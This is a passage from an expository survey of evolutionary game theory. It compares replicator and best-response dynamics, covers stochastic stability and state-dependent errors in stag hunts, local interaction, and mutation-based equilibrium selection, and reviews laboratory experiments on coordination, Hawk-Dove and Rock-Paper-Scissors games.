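All three populations first move towards action 1, which does well against action 5 and becomes less attractive as action 5 disappears. People who copy only best responses leave actions 3 and 4 as quickly as they leave action 5. Because actions 3 and 4 make action 2 risky, their decline makes action 2 the next best response. Under the replicator rule, action 5 does so badly that every other action's share grows as action 5's share shrinks. Actions 3 and 4 stay common enough to make action 2 a bad choice, and action 3 then beats action 4 unless more than N/(N + 1) of the people using either action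 use action 4.

With a mixture of rules, actions 3 and 4 become rare for a while but not rare enough to make action 2 safe. Action 4 earns close to 1 whatever others do, while action 3 earns almost nothing until others play it, so action 4 builds a lead that action 3 cannot close.

### A condition that guarantees overlap

Castro (2018), in *Learning by replicator and best-response*, examines when such a separation is impossible, using the states in which players are indifferent between two actions. With three actions, these states form three lines that cut the triangle into sectors, and a fully mixed equilibrium is a point inside the triangle where all three lines meet. If a pure equilibrium is asymptotically stable, its action is the only best response throughout the sector that contains its corner.

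Castro proves that both dynamics reach a stable pure equilibrium from everywhere in its sector if two conditions hold:

1. The game has an unstable fully mixed equilibrium.
2. Replicator paths that start in the sector never leave it.

The theorem also assumes that no two indifference lines coincide. Best-response paths in the sector run straight to the corner. Under the replicator dynamic, the best action's share rises relative to every other share while the path stays in the sector, and the second condition keeps the path there. The sector keeps a positive area because the indifference lines meet at a point inside the triangle.

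Sometimes the basins match exactly. If the line where two actions earn the same payoff passes through every other corner, the ratio of their shares stays constant along it, so replicator paths cannot cross it. In the earlier game where players earn 1, 2 or 3 for matching and nothing otherwise, every equal-payoff line passes through the other corner. The action with the highest payoff at the start keeps the highest payoff under both dynamics, so both lead to the same equilibrium. Castro draws the paths for eight kinds of three-action game with a fully mixed equilibrium, and in four of them the basins coincide.

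Golman and Page's three-action family does not contradict the theorem, because it has no fully mixed equilibrium when *N* is 2 or more. The Haruvy–Stahl game has none either, but both dynamics reach the same equilibrium there from about 93 per cent of starting points. Castro's conditions are therefore sufficient for overlap but not necessary.

A fully mixed equilibrium is not enough by itself, as Castro shows with another family:

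| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 0 | 6 | −3 − 1/n |
| **Action 2** | −2 − 1/n | 0 | 5 |
| **Action 3** | −1/n | 3 | 0 |

Equal shares are an equilibrium for every *n*, and all-1 is the only strict one. Action 1 beats action 3 at all-1 by only 1/*n*, so a share of action 3 above 1/(3n + 2) can invade. As *n* grows, the replicator basin of all-1 shrinks to zero and almost every starting point leads to equal shares. Under the best-response dynamic, every starting point where action 1 is the best response leads to all-1, and in the limit these points make up 10/21 of the triangle. The mixed equilibrium is stable here, so the first of Castro's conditions fails.

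In this family, action 1 is a strict equilibrium action for every *n*, and it is the initial best response almost half the time even though the overlap between its two basins vanishes as *n* grows. This is possible only because action 1's resistance to action 3 also vanishes. The family is therefore a counterexample to Golman and Page's necessary condition as they originally stated it, for all strict equilibria. In an erratum, they restricted the condition to uniformly evolutionarily stable strategies.

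### A threat that nobody tests

The games so far needed extreme payoffs to separate the two dynamics. With two pools, a very simple game can do it if one side is sometimes indifferent. A firm decides whether to enter a market, and the incumbent decides whether to yield or fight if it does. The entrant's payoff comes first:

| | Yield | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Stay out** | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |

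Entering and yielding is a strict equilibrium. There is also a line of equilibria in which nobody enters and at least half of the incumbents would fight. Theorists usually reject these because the threat to fight is not credible. An incumbent that faces an entrant does better to yield. Subgame perfection rules out such threats by requiring each player's strategy to be optimal from every decision point onwards, including those that play never reaches. Backward induction finds subgame-perfect equilibria by solving the last decision first, and here it leaves only entering and yielding.

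The normal form shows the same weakness in another way. Yielding weakly dominates fighting, meaning it never does worse and sometimes does better. The two do equally well when nobody enters.

Let x be the share of potential entrants that enter and y the share of incumbents that yield. The replicator equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1) and dy/dt = 2xy(1 − y).

Dividing one replicator equation by the other and integrating shows that (1 − x)²/[y(1 − y)] is constant along every path. If 10 per cent enter (x = 0.1) and 10 per cent of incumbents yield (y = 0.1) at the start, the constant is 0.81/0.09 = 9. Entry is unprofitable, so x falls towards zero, where y(1 − y) must equal 1/9. The population settles with nobody entering and about 12.7 per cent of incumbents yielding.

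The best-response dynamic gives a different result from the same start. Potential entrants move towards staying out at first, but yielding is the incumbents' only best response as long as anyone enters. The share of incumbents that yields is 1 − 0.9e^(−t), which passes one-half after about 0.59 units of time, when about 5.6 per cent of potential entrants still enter. Entry then becomes profitable, and the population moves to entering and yielding.

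Fighting survives under the replicator dynamic because its payoff disadvantage shrinks too quickly to eliminate it. The log ratio of yielders to fighters rises at a rate of 2x, and x shrinks so fast that the total rise is only about 0.27. For a strictly dominated strategy, the payoff gap has a positive minimum, so the total rise is unbounded. The best-response dynamic does not depend on the size of the gap. From an interior start, no share reaches zero in finite time, so every opposing strategy stays in use and a weakly dominated strategy is never a best response. Its share therefore falls as e^(−t).

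The replicator dynamic is stricter than the best-response dynamic in one respect. From interior starts, it eliminates strictly dominated mixed strategies, meaning that at least one of the pure strategies in the mixture dies out. The proof uses weighted sums of log shares, as it does for dominated pure strategies. *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* (2011) notes that the best-response dynamic need not eliminate these mixtures.

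The replicator dynamic does not always preserve the threat to fight. Entry dies out only if, at the start, the share of incumbents yielding, y, is below one half and the share of firms entering, x, is below 1 − 2√(y(1 − y)). With 10 per cent yielding, the threshold for x is 40 per cent. The starting points that meet both conditions make up 1/2 − π/8, or about 11 per cent, of the square. This proportion depends on how fast the entrants and incumbents adjust. Making the entrants' payoffs five times as large changes no best response, but it raises the threshold at 10 per cent yielding from 40 to about 92 per cent, because firms stop entering before many more incumbents switch to yielding.

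Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, found the same pattern in a small bargaining game. A proposer either offers an even split of 4, which the responder always accepts, or keeps 3 and offers 1. The responder can refuse this low offer, which leaves both with nothing. Offering the even split corresponds to staying out, and refusing the low offer corresponds to fighting. They proved that every equilibrium in which proposers offer the even split is stable under the replicator dynamic if more than a third of responders would refuse a low offer. None of these equilibria is asymptotically stable, because a few low offers can change the share of responders who would refuse, and nothing returns that share to its earlier value.

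Gale and colleagues also simulated an ultimatum game with 40 units to divide, offers from 1 to 40 and a minimum acceptable offer for each responder. Subgame perfection predicts an offer of 1. Starting from equal shares of all strategies, the replicator dynamic settled at an offer of 9. They point out that a pure best-reply dynamic would not behave this way, because even a tiny payoff difference would make every responder switch to accepting.

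A replicator rule with more memory can also remove weakly dominated strategies. In a second-order version, payoff differences set the acceleration of the log ratios between strategy shares, rather than their speed as in the ordinary rule. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) proves that weakly dominated strategies die out under such rules if the players start at rest. In the entry game, even a brief period of entry sets the log ratio of yielders to fighters rising, and it keeps rising after entry stops, until yielding is common enough to make entry profitable.

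Xu (2016) proved that interior best-response paths reach the backward-induction outcome in every perfect-information game in which no player moves more than once along any course of play, including the entry game. If players can move more than once, Xu's general theorem for games without ties guarantees only that paths approach a connected set of Nash equilibria.

Schlag and Cressman showed in *The Dynamic (In)Stability of Backwards Induction* that, under the replicator dynamic, at most one set of equilibria can attract all nearby interior trajectories, and that play in this set follows the backward-induction path. Such a set always exists when there are at most three decisions in a row. In a longer game, they found trajectories that start close to the backward-induction equilibria, move away and never return.

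## Can noise, mutation or spatial spread make the choice independent of the start?

Without noise, a village where everyone hunts stag keeps doing so forever. Small random errors remove this dependence on history. Suppose that in each round, each hunter goes against the best-response rule with probability ε. The others either play a best response to the current state or keep their action. The errors may be slips, experiments or the choices of newcomers who don't know the local custom.

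The village can now get from any state to any other, so no custom is permanent. Since there are also finitely many states, the process has exactly one long-run distribution, which gives the fraction of time the village spends in each state, wherever it starts. When ε is small, the village spends almost all its time at all-stag or all-hare. A state is stochastically stable if its share of the time stays positive as ε goes to zero.

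Foster and Young's *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990) introduced stochastic stability and showed that it differs from both evolutionary stability and being an attractor. Mailath, Kandori and Rob's *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993) applied the idea to a finite population with continual mutations. In Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), players respond to incomplete information about past play. According to Weidenholzer's survey *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (2010), errors select the risk-dominant equilibrium of a two-by-two coordination game in both 1993 models.

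### Counting errors

In a village of 20 stag hunters, each plays against the other 19. If four switch to hare by mistake, each remaining stag hunter still faces 15 stag hunters among 19 opponents, or 79 per cent, and keeps hunting stag. If five switch, each faces only 14, or 74 per cent, which is below the 75 per cent threshold. The remaining stag hunters then prefer hare, and the village can move to all-hare. Leaving all-hare takes 15 errors, because a hare hunter switches only if at least 15 of the other 19 hunt stag.

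With an error rate ε of 5 per cent, at least five of the 20 hunters err in the same round about once in 390 rounds, and at least 15 do so about once in 3 × 10¹⁵ rounds. As ε falls, these probabilities shrink as ε⁵ and ε¹⁵. The time spent at all-stag relative to all-hare therefore shrinks as ε¹⁰, so only all-hare is stochastically stable.

Finding the stochastically stable equilibrium in a game with more than two stable equilibria can require comparing the transitions between all of them. *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability* (Ellison 2000) gives a shortcut. The radius of an equilibrium is the smallest number of errors that can take play out of its basin of attraction. The coradius is the number of errors needed to reach the equilibrium from the state where that number is largest. If the radius exceeds the coradius, the equilibrium is the only stochastically stable one, and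 the expected time to reach it is at most of order 1/ε raised to the power of the coradius. In the village of 20, all-hare has a radius of 15 and a coradius of 5.

The earlier game in which traders choose effort 1, 2 or 3 shows how this works with three equilibria. Effort 2 is the best response when average effort is between 1.5 and 2.5. If everyone chooses 1, a quarter of the traders can raise the average to 1.5 by mistakenly choosing 3. If everyone chooses 3, a quarter can lower it to 2.5 by mistakenly choosing 1. But if everyone chooses 2, half must make the same mistake to move it to 1.5 or 2.5. In a large population, errors therefore select the middle equilibrium, where each trader earns 2.5, although each would earn 5 if everyone chose 3.

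Ellison's test has a stronger version for changes that can happen in stages. Weidenholzer recounts Ellison's example of a mouse that needs two mutations to become a bat. If the mouse can survive with the flap of skin produced by the first mutation, the second can come much later, and the wait is of order 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The modified coradius allows for this by subtracting the radius of each intermediate stable state along the route. Both versions are sufficient conditions, so some games pass neither.

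### What if some states produce fewer errors?

Counting errors assumes that they are equally likely in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, argue that this assumption fits poorly with the usual interpretation of errors as experiments. People who already get the highest payoff in the game have little reason to experiment, while people at a worse equilibrium may experiment in the hope of reaching a better one.

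Suppose the 20 hunters err at rate ε⁴ when stag is the best response and at rate ε otherwise. Leaving all-stag still takes five errors, but their joint probability is now of order ε²⁰. Leaving all-hare has a probability of order ε¹⁵, so all-stag becomes the stochastically stable state. Any exponent above 3 would have the same effect, but reducing the error rate by a constant factor would not. If hunters erred at rate ε/10 when stag is the best response, all-hare would still be stochastically stable.

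Bergin and Lipman prove that, for any process without errors and any of its long-run distributions, one can choose small error rates so that the process with errors has a long-run distribution as close as desired to that one. Errors can therefore select any strict equilibrium, or divide the time between several in any proportion. They conclude that a prediction needs an account of why people err, and they do not claim that all such error rates are reasonable.

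One such account is that people make costly mistakes less often. Staudigl (2012), in *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games*, compares three standard forms of noise by how fast the probability of a mistake falls as noise vanishes. If hunters switch one at a time, the difficulty of leaving an equilibrium is the sum of the difficulties of the mistakes along the way. For a large population playing the stag hunt, the sums per head are:

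| Type of noise | Difficulty of a mistake that costs π | Leaving all-stag | Leaving all-hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uniform errors** | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| **Logit** | π | 1/8 | 9/8 |
| **Probit (normally distributed payoff shocks)** | π²/2 | 1/24 | 9/8 |

Hare is selected in all three cases, and by a wider margin when the payoff lost through a mistake matters. Its basin is wider than stag's, and mistakes near all-hare reduce a player's payoff by up to 3, compared with at most 1 near all-stag. Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, lists several other models of state-dependent errors that favour the risk-dominant equilibrium under certain conditions. So Bergin and Lipman's theorem does not make every outcome equally plausible. But Staudigl concludes that this research will not yield a robust theory of equilibrium selection.

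Adding an option that players would never choose deliberately can also change the result, an objection Weidenholzer attributes to Kim and Wong. Suppose hunters can also commit sabotage, which always earns the saboteur less than hunting either animal. Meeting a saboteur gives a stag hunter −60 and a hare hunter −120. If one of 20 hare hunters commits sabotage by mistake, another hunter's total payoff from 19 meetings is 18 × 3 − 120 = −66 from hare and −60 from stag. Errors now select stag, because one error can move the village from hare to stag, while leaving stag still takes five.

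### How long is the long run?

A village of 200 in which everyone hunts stag leaves that state only if about 50 hunters err in the same round. With an error rate of 5 per cent, that happens about once in 5 × 10²⁰ rounds. Mailath and colleagues recognised this problem themselves. According to Weidenholzer, their example is the QWERTY keyboard, which has so many users that people experimenting independently are very unlikely to displace it within a reasonable time, even if a better layout exists.

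Sandholm concludes that, except over very long horizons, modellers may do better to use deterministic dynamics and accept that the outcome depends on history. If the error rate falls over time or the population grows, the outcome may still depend on the starting point no matter how long the process runs.

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, showed that the wait depends on who meets whom. Suppose the hunters live around a circle and each plays only with the two nearest neighbours. A hunter with one stag-hunting and one hare-hunting neighbour earns an average of 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so hare is better. If one person in a stag village switches to hare by mistake, both neighbours prefer hare. Once one of them switches too, the two adjacent hare hunters have no reason to go back, and hare spreads around the circle.

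One error can therefore be enough to leave all-stag, however large the village is, so the expected wait is of order 1/ε. Leaving all-hare is much harder, because any two adjacent hare hunters will eventually convert everyone else. In a village of 20, at least ten hunters must err at once to leave no such pair. Local interaction thus selects the same equilibrium as before but gets there much sooner:

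| Village of 20 | Errors needed to leave all-stag | Errors needed to leave all-hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone meets everyone** | 5 | 15 |
| **Each hunter meets two neighbours** | 1 | 10 |

Local interaction also weakens the other two objections. If hunters at all-stag err at rate ε⁴, leaving all-stag on the circle has a probability of order ε⁴, compared with ε¹⁰ for leaving all-hare, so hare is still selected. Weidenholzer credits Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi with the general argument, which is that the number of errors needed to establish the risk-dominant equilibrium stays fixed as the population grows, while the number needed to upset it keeps rising. In a large enough population, the risk-dominant equilibrium is therefore still selected despite a given difference in error rates. Weidenholzer shows that it is also still selected when dominated strategies are added, because one person's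 strange behaviour affects only that person's neighbours.

These replies assume that people cannot choose their neighbours. If hunters can move between locations, stag hunters can leave a nearby hare hunter and find other stag hunters, so the hare hunter no longer converts them. Weidenholzer reports that models with free movement can select the payoff-dominant equilibrium for this reason. If some people cannot move, the two customs may coexist.

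### When imitators make the mistakes

Best responders leave stag because they compare what each action would earn against the whole population, but imitators may see only what people actually earned. Suppose hunters are paired at random once per round and then copy whoever earned the most. In a hare village, two people who mistakenly hunt stag may be paired with each other. They earn 4 each while everyone else earns at most 3, so the others copy them. Two errors can therefore move a hare village of any size to stag. Returning to hare takes many more errors, because a few mistaken hare hunters earn only 3 while pairs of stag hunters still earn 4.

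Robson and Vega-Redondo showed in 1996 that imitation with random pairing selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Sandholm attributes this to people responding to the results of a single round of matches instead of expected payoffs, which can switch the long-run choice from the risk-dominant to the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, put the noise into learning. In their model, one person at a time reconsiders their strategy and abandons it if its payoff, plus a random shock, falls short of a fixed aspiration. Someone who abandons a strategy then usually copies a person chosen at random. Rare mutations bring back strategies that have disappeared. The replicator dynamic approximates this process for large populations over limited periods. Over much longer periods, which Binmore and Samuelson call the ultralong run, random events move the population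 back and forth between equilibria.

In one model, people sometimes reconsider their strategy and may abandon it. When the population is large and mutations are rare, the strategy that takes over is the one whose probability of being abandoned has the lower average logarithm across all population states. For example, suppose that in a stag hunt a share of a stag is worth 5, a hare is worth 3, and the probability of abandoning a strategy is 1 minus one-fifth of its average payoff. Hare hunters who reconsider then give up hare with probability 0.4, and stag hunters give up stag with probability 1 − x, where x is the share of the population hunting stag. The average logarithm is about −0.92 for hare and −1 for stag, so stag wins, even though hare is risk-dominant because stag is the better choice only when x is above 60 per cent.

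Muddlers settle on stag because they almost never give it up when nearly everyone else hunts stag. Under best response with uniform errors, a population leaves an equilibrium by jumping out of its basin of attraction, so only the width of the basin matters. Muddlers leave one at a time, so the difficulty of each step matters too. But if people who reconsider also abandon their strategy for unrelated reasons more than about 5 per cent of the time, they settle on hare again.

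Binmore and Samuelson's process is also faster than Mailath and colleagues' model, because a single mutation is enough to bring back a missing strategy and noisy learning can then spread it. In an example with 100 people, where the risk-dominant strategy is worthwhile once a third of a person's opponents use it, the expected wait at a mutation rate of 0.001 is about 3 × 10⁵ periods, compared with about 1.7 × 10⁷² in Mailath and colleagues' model.

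### Waves that spread through space

Randomness in individual choices is not essential for one equilibrium to displace another. Hofbauer describes a deterministic model in which people live along an infinite line, play with those nearby and move about at random. Let *p* be the share using strategy 1 at position *z*, and let a₁ and a₂ again be the losses from deviating alone from equilibria 1 and 2. The replicator dynamic with migration is

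∂p/∂t = p(1 − p)[(a₁ + a₂)p − a₂] + d ∂²p/∂z².

The first term on the right is the ordinary replicator dynamic at that position. The second describes migration at rate *d*, which smooths out differences between neighbouring places.

Suppose everyone far to the left uses strategy 1 and everyone far to the right uses strategy 2. A boundary forms between them and moves at a constant speed without changing shape. Its direction depends on the sign of the replicator term integrated over *p* from 0 to 1, which is (a₁ − a₂)/12. Strategy 1 therefore replaces strategy 2 exactly when a₁ exceeds a₂, which is also the condition for strategy 1 to be risk dominant. In the stag hunt, where the losses are 1 for stag and 3 for hare, hare advances at a speed of √(d/2), or about 0.71 units of distance per unit of time if *d* is 1.

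The start still matters a little, since a line on which everyone hunts stag stays that way. But if nearly everyone on a long enough stretch starts out hunting hare, hare hunting eventually takes over at every position, whatever people elsewhere do at first.

With two populations, let b₁ and b₂ be the second role's losses from deviating from equilibria 1 and 2. If both roles lose more by deviating from equilibrium 1 than from equilibrium 2, equilibrium 1 drives out equilibrium 2. If one role loses more by deviating from equilibrium 1 and the other by deviating from equilibrium 2, which equilibrium drives out the other can depend on how quickly each population adjusts. The risk-dominant equilibrium drives out the other when a₁ + a₂ equals b₁ + b₂, but not always otherwise.

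### Reducing mutation from a high level to zero

Hofbauer's other deterministic method adds mutation to the replicator dynamic:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[uᵢ(x) − ū(x)] + ε(1 − nxᵢ),

where *n* is the number of strategies. Mutation raises the share of strategies used by less than 1/*n* of the population and lowers the share of the others. When ε is very large, the only rest point is close to an even split. As ε falls, the rest point moves. For almost every game, a single smooth path of rest points leads from the even split to one Nash equilibrium, which is the one the method selects.

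In the one-population stag hunt, the share hunting stag along this path is 25 per cent when ε is 0.75, about 10 per cent when it is 0.29, and zero in the limit, so the path selects hare. When ε is below about 0.074, a separate branch of rest points exists near all-stag, and a population that starts near all-stag can stay there. The method removes the influence of history only if mutation is high enough at first to bring every population to the same state.

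With two populations, the method can disagree with risk dominance. Consider a coordination game that pays (a₁, b₁) at equilibrium 1, (a₂, b₂) at equilibrium 2 and nothing otherwise. Hofbauer finds that the path leads to equilibrium 1 when

√a₁ + √b₁ > √a₂ + √b₂.

The square roots come from the point at which the path switches from one equilibrium to the other. Hofbauer eliminates ε from the two rest-point equations and looks for the payoffs at which the branches meet. When the two roles prefer different equilibria, this happens when (√a₁ − √a₂)² = (√b₁ − √b₂)², meaning that their opposing preferences are equally strong when measured by differences between square roots.

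The same criterion appears in a different model, in which players choose mixed strategies and receive a bonus proportional to the sum of the logarithms of their probabilities, which discourages them from neglecting any strategy. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, report that as the bonus shrinks to zero, the model selects the equilibrium with the larger sum of square roots. They also apply such methods to a small public goods game, where a cooperative equilibrium can be selected if punishment is strong enough.

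Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's limiting logit equilibrium is the end of a similar path that uses the logit rule instead of mutation. The path starts with so much noise that players choose all strategies equally often, then follows the rest point as noise falls to zero. The threshold at which the path leads to one equilibrium rather than the other differs from the one given by the square-root formula.

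Suppose equilibrium 1 pays (9, 1) and equilibrium 2 pays (3.5, 3.5). The criteria disagree:

| Criterion | Equilibrium 1 | Equilibrium 2 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Product of losses (risk dominance)** | 9 | 12.25 | 2 |
| **Share of one population that must err to leave** | 22% | 28% | 2 |
| **Sum of square roots** | 4 | 3.74 | 1 |

Equilibrium 1 is easier to leave because column players have little at stake there. If just over 22 per cent of row players use the other strategy, column players do better to switch, and the remaining row players then follow. Reducing mutation from a high level leads to equilibrium 1 instead, because row players have more at stake at the even split, where their better strategy earns them 2.75 more than the other, compared with 1.25 for column players. As mutation falls, row players move towards equilibrium 1 strongly enough to bring column players with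 them. The logit path also leads to equilibrium 1. At a noise level of 2, about 82 per cent of row players and 52 per cent of column players already use strategy 1.

The square-root result depends on the units in which each role's payoffs are measured. Halving the row player's payoffs does not affect risk dominance, but it changes the sums to 3.12 for equilibrium 1 and 3.19 for equilibrium 2, so the path now leads to equilibrium 2. Rescaling can also reverse the direction of a travelling wave. In this game, equilibrium 2 drives out equilibrium 1 if the row player's payoffs are scaled so that a₁ + a₂ equals b₁ + b₂, but the reverse happens if the row player's payoffs are large enough.

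## Do people in experiments behave as these dynamics predict?

In a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs, decide who meets whom and sometimes choose the starting state. They have tested three predictions in particular: that the starting state determines which stable equilibrium players reach, that splitting a population in two changes which equilibria are stable, and that play moves in cycles in some games.

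### Groups on either side of a boundary

Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1997), in *Adaptive behavior and coordination failure*, designed a coordination game to test whether groups diverge at the boundary between two basins of attraction under fictitious play. Ten groups of seven people played 15 rounds each. Each round, everyone chose a number from 1 to 14 and earned an amount that depended on that number and the group's median. Everyone had the full payoff table, and the experimenters announced only the median after each round.

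The game has one equilibrium in which everyone chooses 3 and earns 60 cents a round, and another in which everyone chooses 12 and earns $1.12. If everyone best-responded to the previous round's median, a group that started with a median of 7 would move to 5, 4 and then 3, while a group that started with a median of 8 would move to 10, 11 and then 12.

Five groups started with a median of 7 or below, and all went to 3. The other five started at 8 or above and went to 12. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, calls the convergence almost perfect, but adds that a learning rule can predict how often each equilibrium will occur only if we also know the distribution of first-round medians.

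These subjects could not copy a successful player, because they never saw anyone else's choice or earnings, but imitators would have moved the same way. When the median is 7, choosing 4, 5 or 6 pays more than choosing 7, and choosing 8 pays less. When the median is 8, choosing 9 or 10 pays more than choosing 8. The experiment is good evidence that basins of attraction matter, but it cannot show which rule produced them.

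An earlier experiment by the same team, *Selection Dynamics, Asymptotic Stability, and Adaptive Behavior* (1994), used a game in which the stable equilibria under simultaneous best response differ from those under a rule with inertia. The rule with inertia predicted the outcomes more accurately. This favours models like the best-response dynamic, in which the population moves only part of the way towards the best response at a time.

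### Stag hunts with the same boundary but different incentives

Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) varied how much people gain by choosing the better action. Groups of eight played one of three stag hunts for 75 rounds, with random pairing in each round:

| Incentive to best-respond | Stag against stag | Stag against hare | Hare against stag | Hare against hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Large** | 45 | 0 | 35 | 40 |
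| **Medium** | 45 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| **Small** | 45 | 0 | 42 | 12 |

In all three games, stag is the better choice only if more than 80 per cent of the others hunt stag. The replicator and best-response dynamics therefore lead to the same equilibrium in all three games from any given mixed start other than 80 per cent stag. If x is the share hunting stag, stag's payoff advantage is 50(x − 0.8) in the first game and 15(x − 0.8) in the last, so the replicator dynamic moves more than three times as fast in the first, while the best-response dynamic moves equally fast in both.

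Battalio and colleagues found that people best-respond more often, and react more to the history of play, when the incentive is larger. Exact best response cannot explain this, but the replicator dynamic and the logit rule both can.

The three games also differ in how safe hare is. It pays 35 or 40 in the first game and 42 or 12 in the last, while stag always pays 45 or 0. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* separated the effect of this riskiness from that of the incentive. People hunted stag just as often when the incentive rose and the ratio of the two actions' payoff ranges stayed constant, but the frequencies changed sharply when the ratio changed and the incentive stayed constant. A larger incentive still made people more responsive to past play. Neither dynamic depends separately on the spread of an action's payoffs, but the spread may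 affect what people choose in the first round, and so which basin they start in.

### Hawks and doves in one pool and in two

The theory of Hawk-Dove makes an unusually sharp prediction: the mixed equilibrium is stable in one population and unstable in two. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested it with 94 students in eight sessions, using these payoffs:

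| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0 | 15 |
| **Dove** | 3 | 9 |

Each session had 20 periods of two minutes. Subjects could switch action whenever they liked and earned money continuously against the average of their opponents' current actions. In half the periods, everyone played against everyone else. In the other half, the computer divided them into two groups of about six, and each person played only against the other group. The experimenters never told subjects which arrangement they were in, and the screen looked the same in both.

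With one population, the hawk share should settle at 2/3, and it reached that level within seconds and stayed close. With two populations, one group should become all hawks and earn 15 each, while the other becomes all doves and earns 3 each. Despite this inequality, the groups did move apart, and by the end of a period their hawk shares differed by about 60 percentage points on average. When the same people played as one population, the difference was about 23 points, and chance alone would produce 21.

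The two groups did not separate completely. On average, one person in the more hawkish group still played dove, and one or two in the other group still played hawk. At the predicted equilibrium, a hawk who switches to dove loses 6 and a dove who switches to hawk loses only 3, so the incentive to conform is weaker in the dovish group. The size of the payoff gap seems to matter here, as it did in the stag hunts.

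In one-population periods, only about 60 per cent of people were using the better-paid action at any moment. This is not strong evidence against the theory, because the two actions earned almost the same once the hawk share had reached 2/3. Most people also did not randomise in the equilibrium proportions. According to the experiment's *Online Appendices*, about half mostly kept to one action. This is closer to Nash's mass-action interpretation, in which the equilibrium proportions describe how many people in the population use each action, and individuals need not randomise.

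Oprea and colleagues also tested whether the start decides which group becomes the hawks. They gave everyone a random action at the beginning of each period, and the two groups started with different hawk shares in 58 of the periods they analysed. Under both the replicator and the best-response dynamic, the group that starts with more hawks should end up as the hawks. The results were more complicated:

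| Random start | What happened |
|---|---|
| **One group above 2/3 hawks and the other below, as at the end of the previous period** | The same group became the hawks about 90 per cent of the time |
| **One group above 2/3 and the other below, but with the roles reversed** | Each group became the hawks about half of the time |
| **Both groups above 2/3, or both below** | The previous outcome usually returned, whichever group started with more hawks |

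So the starting state matters when it clearly favours one group, but people also remember the previous period. In both dynamics, future play depends only on the current state, and neither accounts for that memory.

Hawk play also rose further at first than the dynamics predict. From an even split, a hawk earns 7.5 and a dove 6, so both groups should become more hawkish until one of them reaches 2/3 hawks. In later two-population periods, the overall hawk share rose above 2/3 before falling. Oprea and colleagues suggest that the groups fought brief vendettas, which faded as they proved costly.

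### Do people go round in circles?

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2012), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, looked for cycles with 88 subjects in 11 groups of eight. Each group played 25 periods of three minutes, switching games every five periods. In this table of the two main games, each cell gives a player's payoff in the unstable game, then in the stable one:

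| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 60, 36 | 0, 24 | 66, 66 |
| **Paper** | 72, 96 | 60, 36 | 30, 30 |
| **Scissors** | 0, 24 | 72, 96 | 60, 36 |

Both games have the same single equilibrium, with 25 per cent rock, 25 per cent paper and 50 per cent scissors, where everyone earns 48. In the unstable game, the payoff from losing is much further below the draw payoff than the payoff from winning is above it, so both dynamics spiral away from the equilibrium. In the stable game the reverse holds, and both converge.

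Each person played against the average of the whole group. A coloured map on the screen showed what every pure or mixed strategy would currently earn. In some periods, people could adjust continuously, with the computer carrying out their choices either instantly or slowly. In others, they made one choice in each of 20 rounds. Cason and colleagues counted how often the group's average strategy crossed a line running out from the equilibrium, in the predicted direction and against it:

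| Adjustment | Crossings per period, stable game (with, against) | Crossings per period, unstable game (with, against) | Mean squared distance from equilibrium (stable, unstable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Continuous, slow** | 9.3, 0.9 | 8.3, 0.0 | 0.014, 0.044 |
| **Continuous, instant** | 24.1, 5.8 | 30.3, 1.9 | 0.039, 0.112 |
| **Rounds, mixtures allowed** | 2.1, 1.3 | 1.8, 0.3 | 0.048, 0.089 |
| **Rounds, pure strategies only** | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.093, 0.129 |

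People cycled when they could adjust continuously, nearly always in the predicted direction. In a third game, which reversed the cycle of best responses, groups crossed the line 8.5 times per period in the new predicted direction and 0.3 times in the opposite one. Play was also farther from equilibrium in the unstable game under every kind of adjustment.

Two earlier experiments with games of this type were played in rounds and reported no cycles. Chance makes cycles hard to see in that setting. If eight people each chose a pure strategy independently with the equilibrium probabilities, the mean squared distance would be 0.078, not far below the 0.093 that Cason and colleagues measured in the stable game.

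The theory clearly fails to predict the cycles in the stable game. The growth rates that Cason and colleagues calculate imply that, near the equilibrium, each circuit under the replicator dynamic should shrink a deviation by a factor of about 11. After nine circuits, almost none of the deviation should remain, yet the groups were still cycling at the end of the period. Random choices or slow reactions may have kept restarting the cycles.

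In the unstable game, the cycles were smaller than either dynamic predicts. Under the replicator dynamic, the population approaches the edges of the triangle and stays near each corner for longer and longer, where its squared distance from the equilibrium is at least 0.375. Under the best-response dynamic, it approaches the Shapley triangle, where the mean squared distance is 0.181. The observed values of 0.044 to 0.129 fit a logit rule with a lot of noise, which produces a smaller loop. The fit is loose because the noise level has to vary with how people adjust.

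The unstable games also test whether average play follows the equilibrium or the Shapley triangle. In the main unstable game, the average over the triangle is 24 per cent rock, 31 per cent paper and 45 per cent scissors. Cason and colleagues compared 15 observed frequencies from the two unstable games with both predictions. They rejected the equilibrium in 11 cases and the triangle's average in three. Average earnings were above the equilibrium level of 48 in every treatment, as expected if play follows the triangle. But the main unstable game with slow adjustment produced the most regular cycles, and its average play was closer to the equilibrium, at 23 per cent rock, 28 per cent paper and 49 per cent scissors.

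### Can the data tell imitation from best response?

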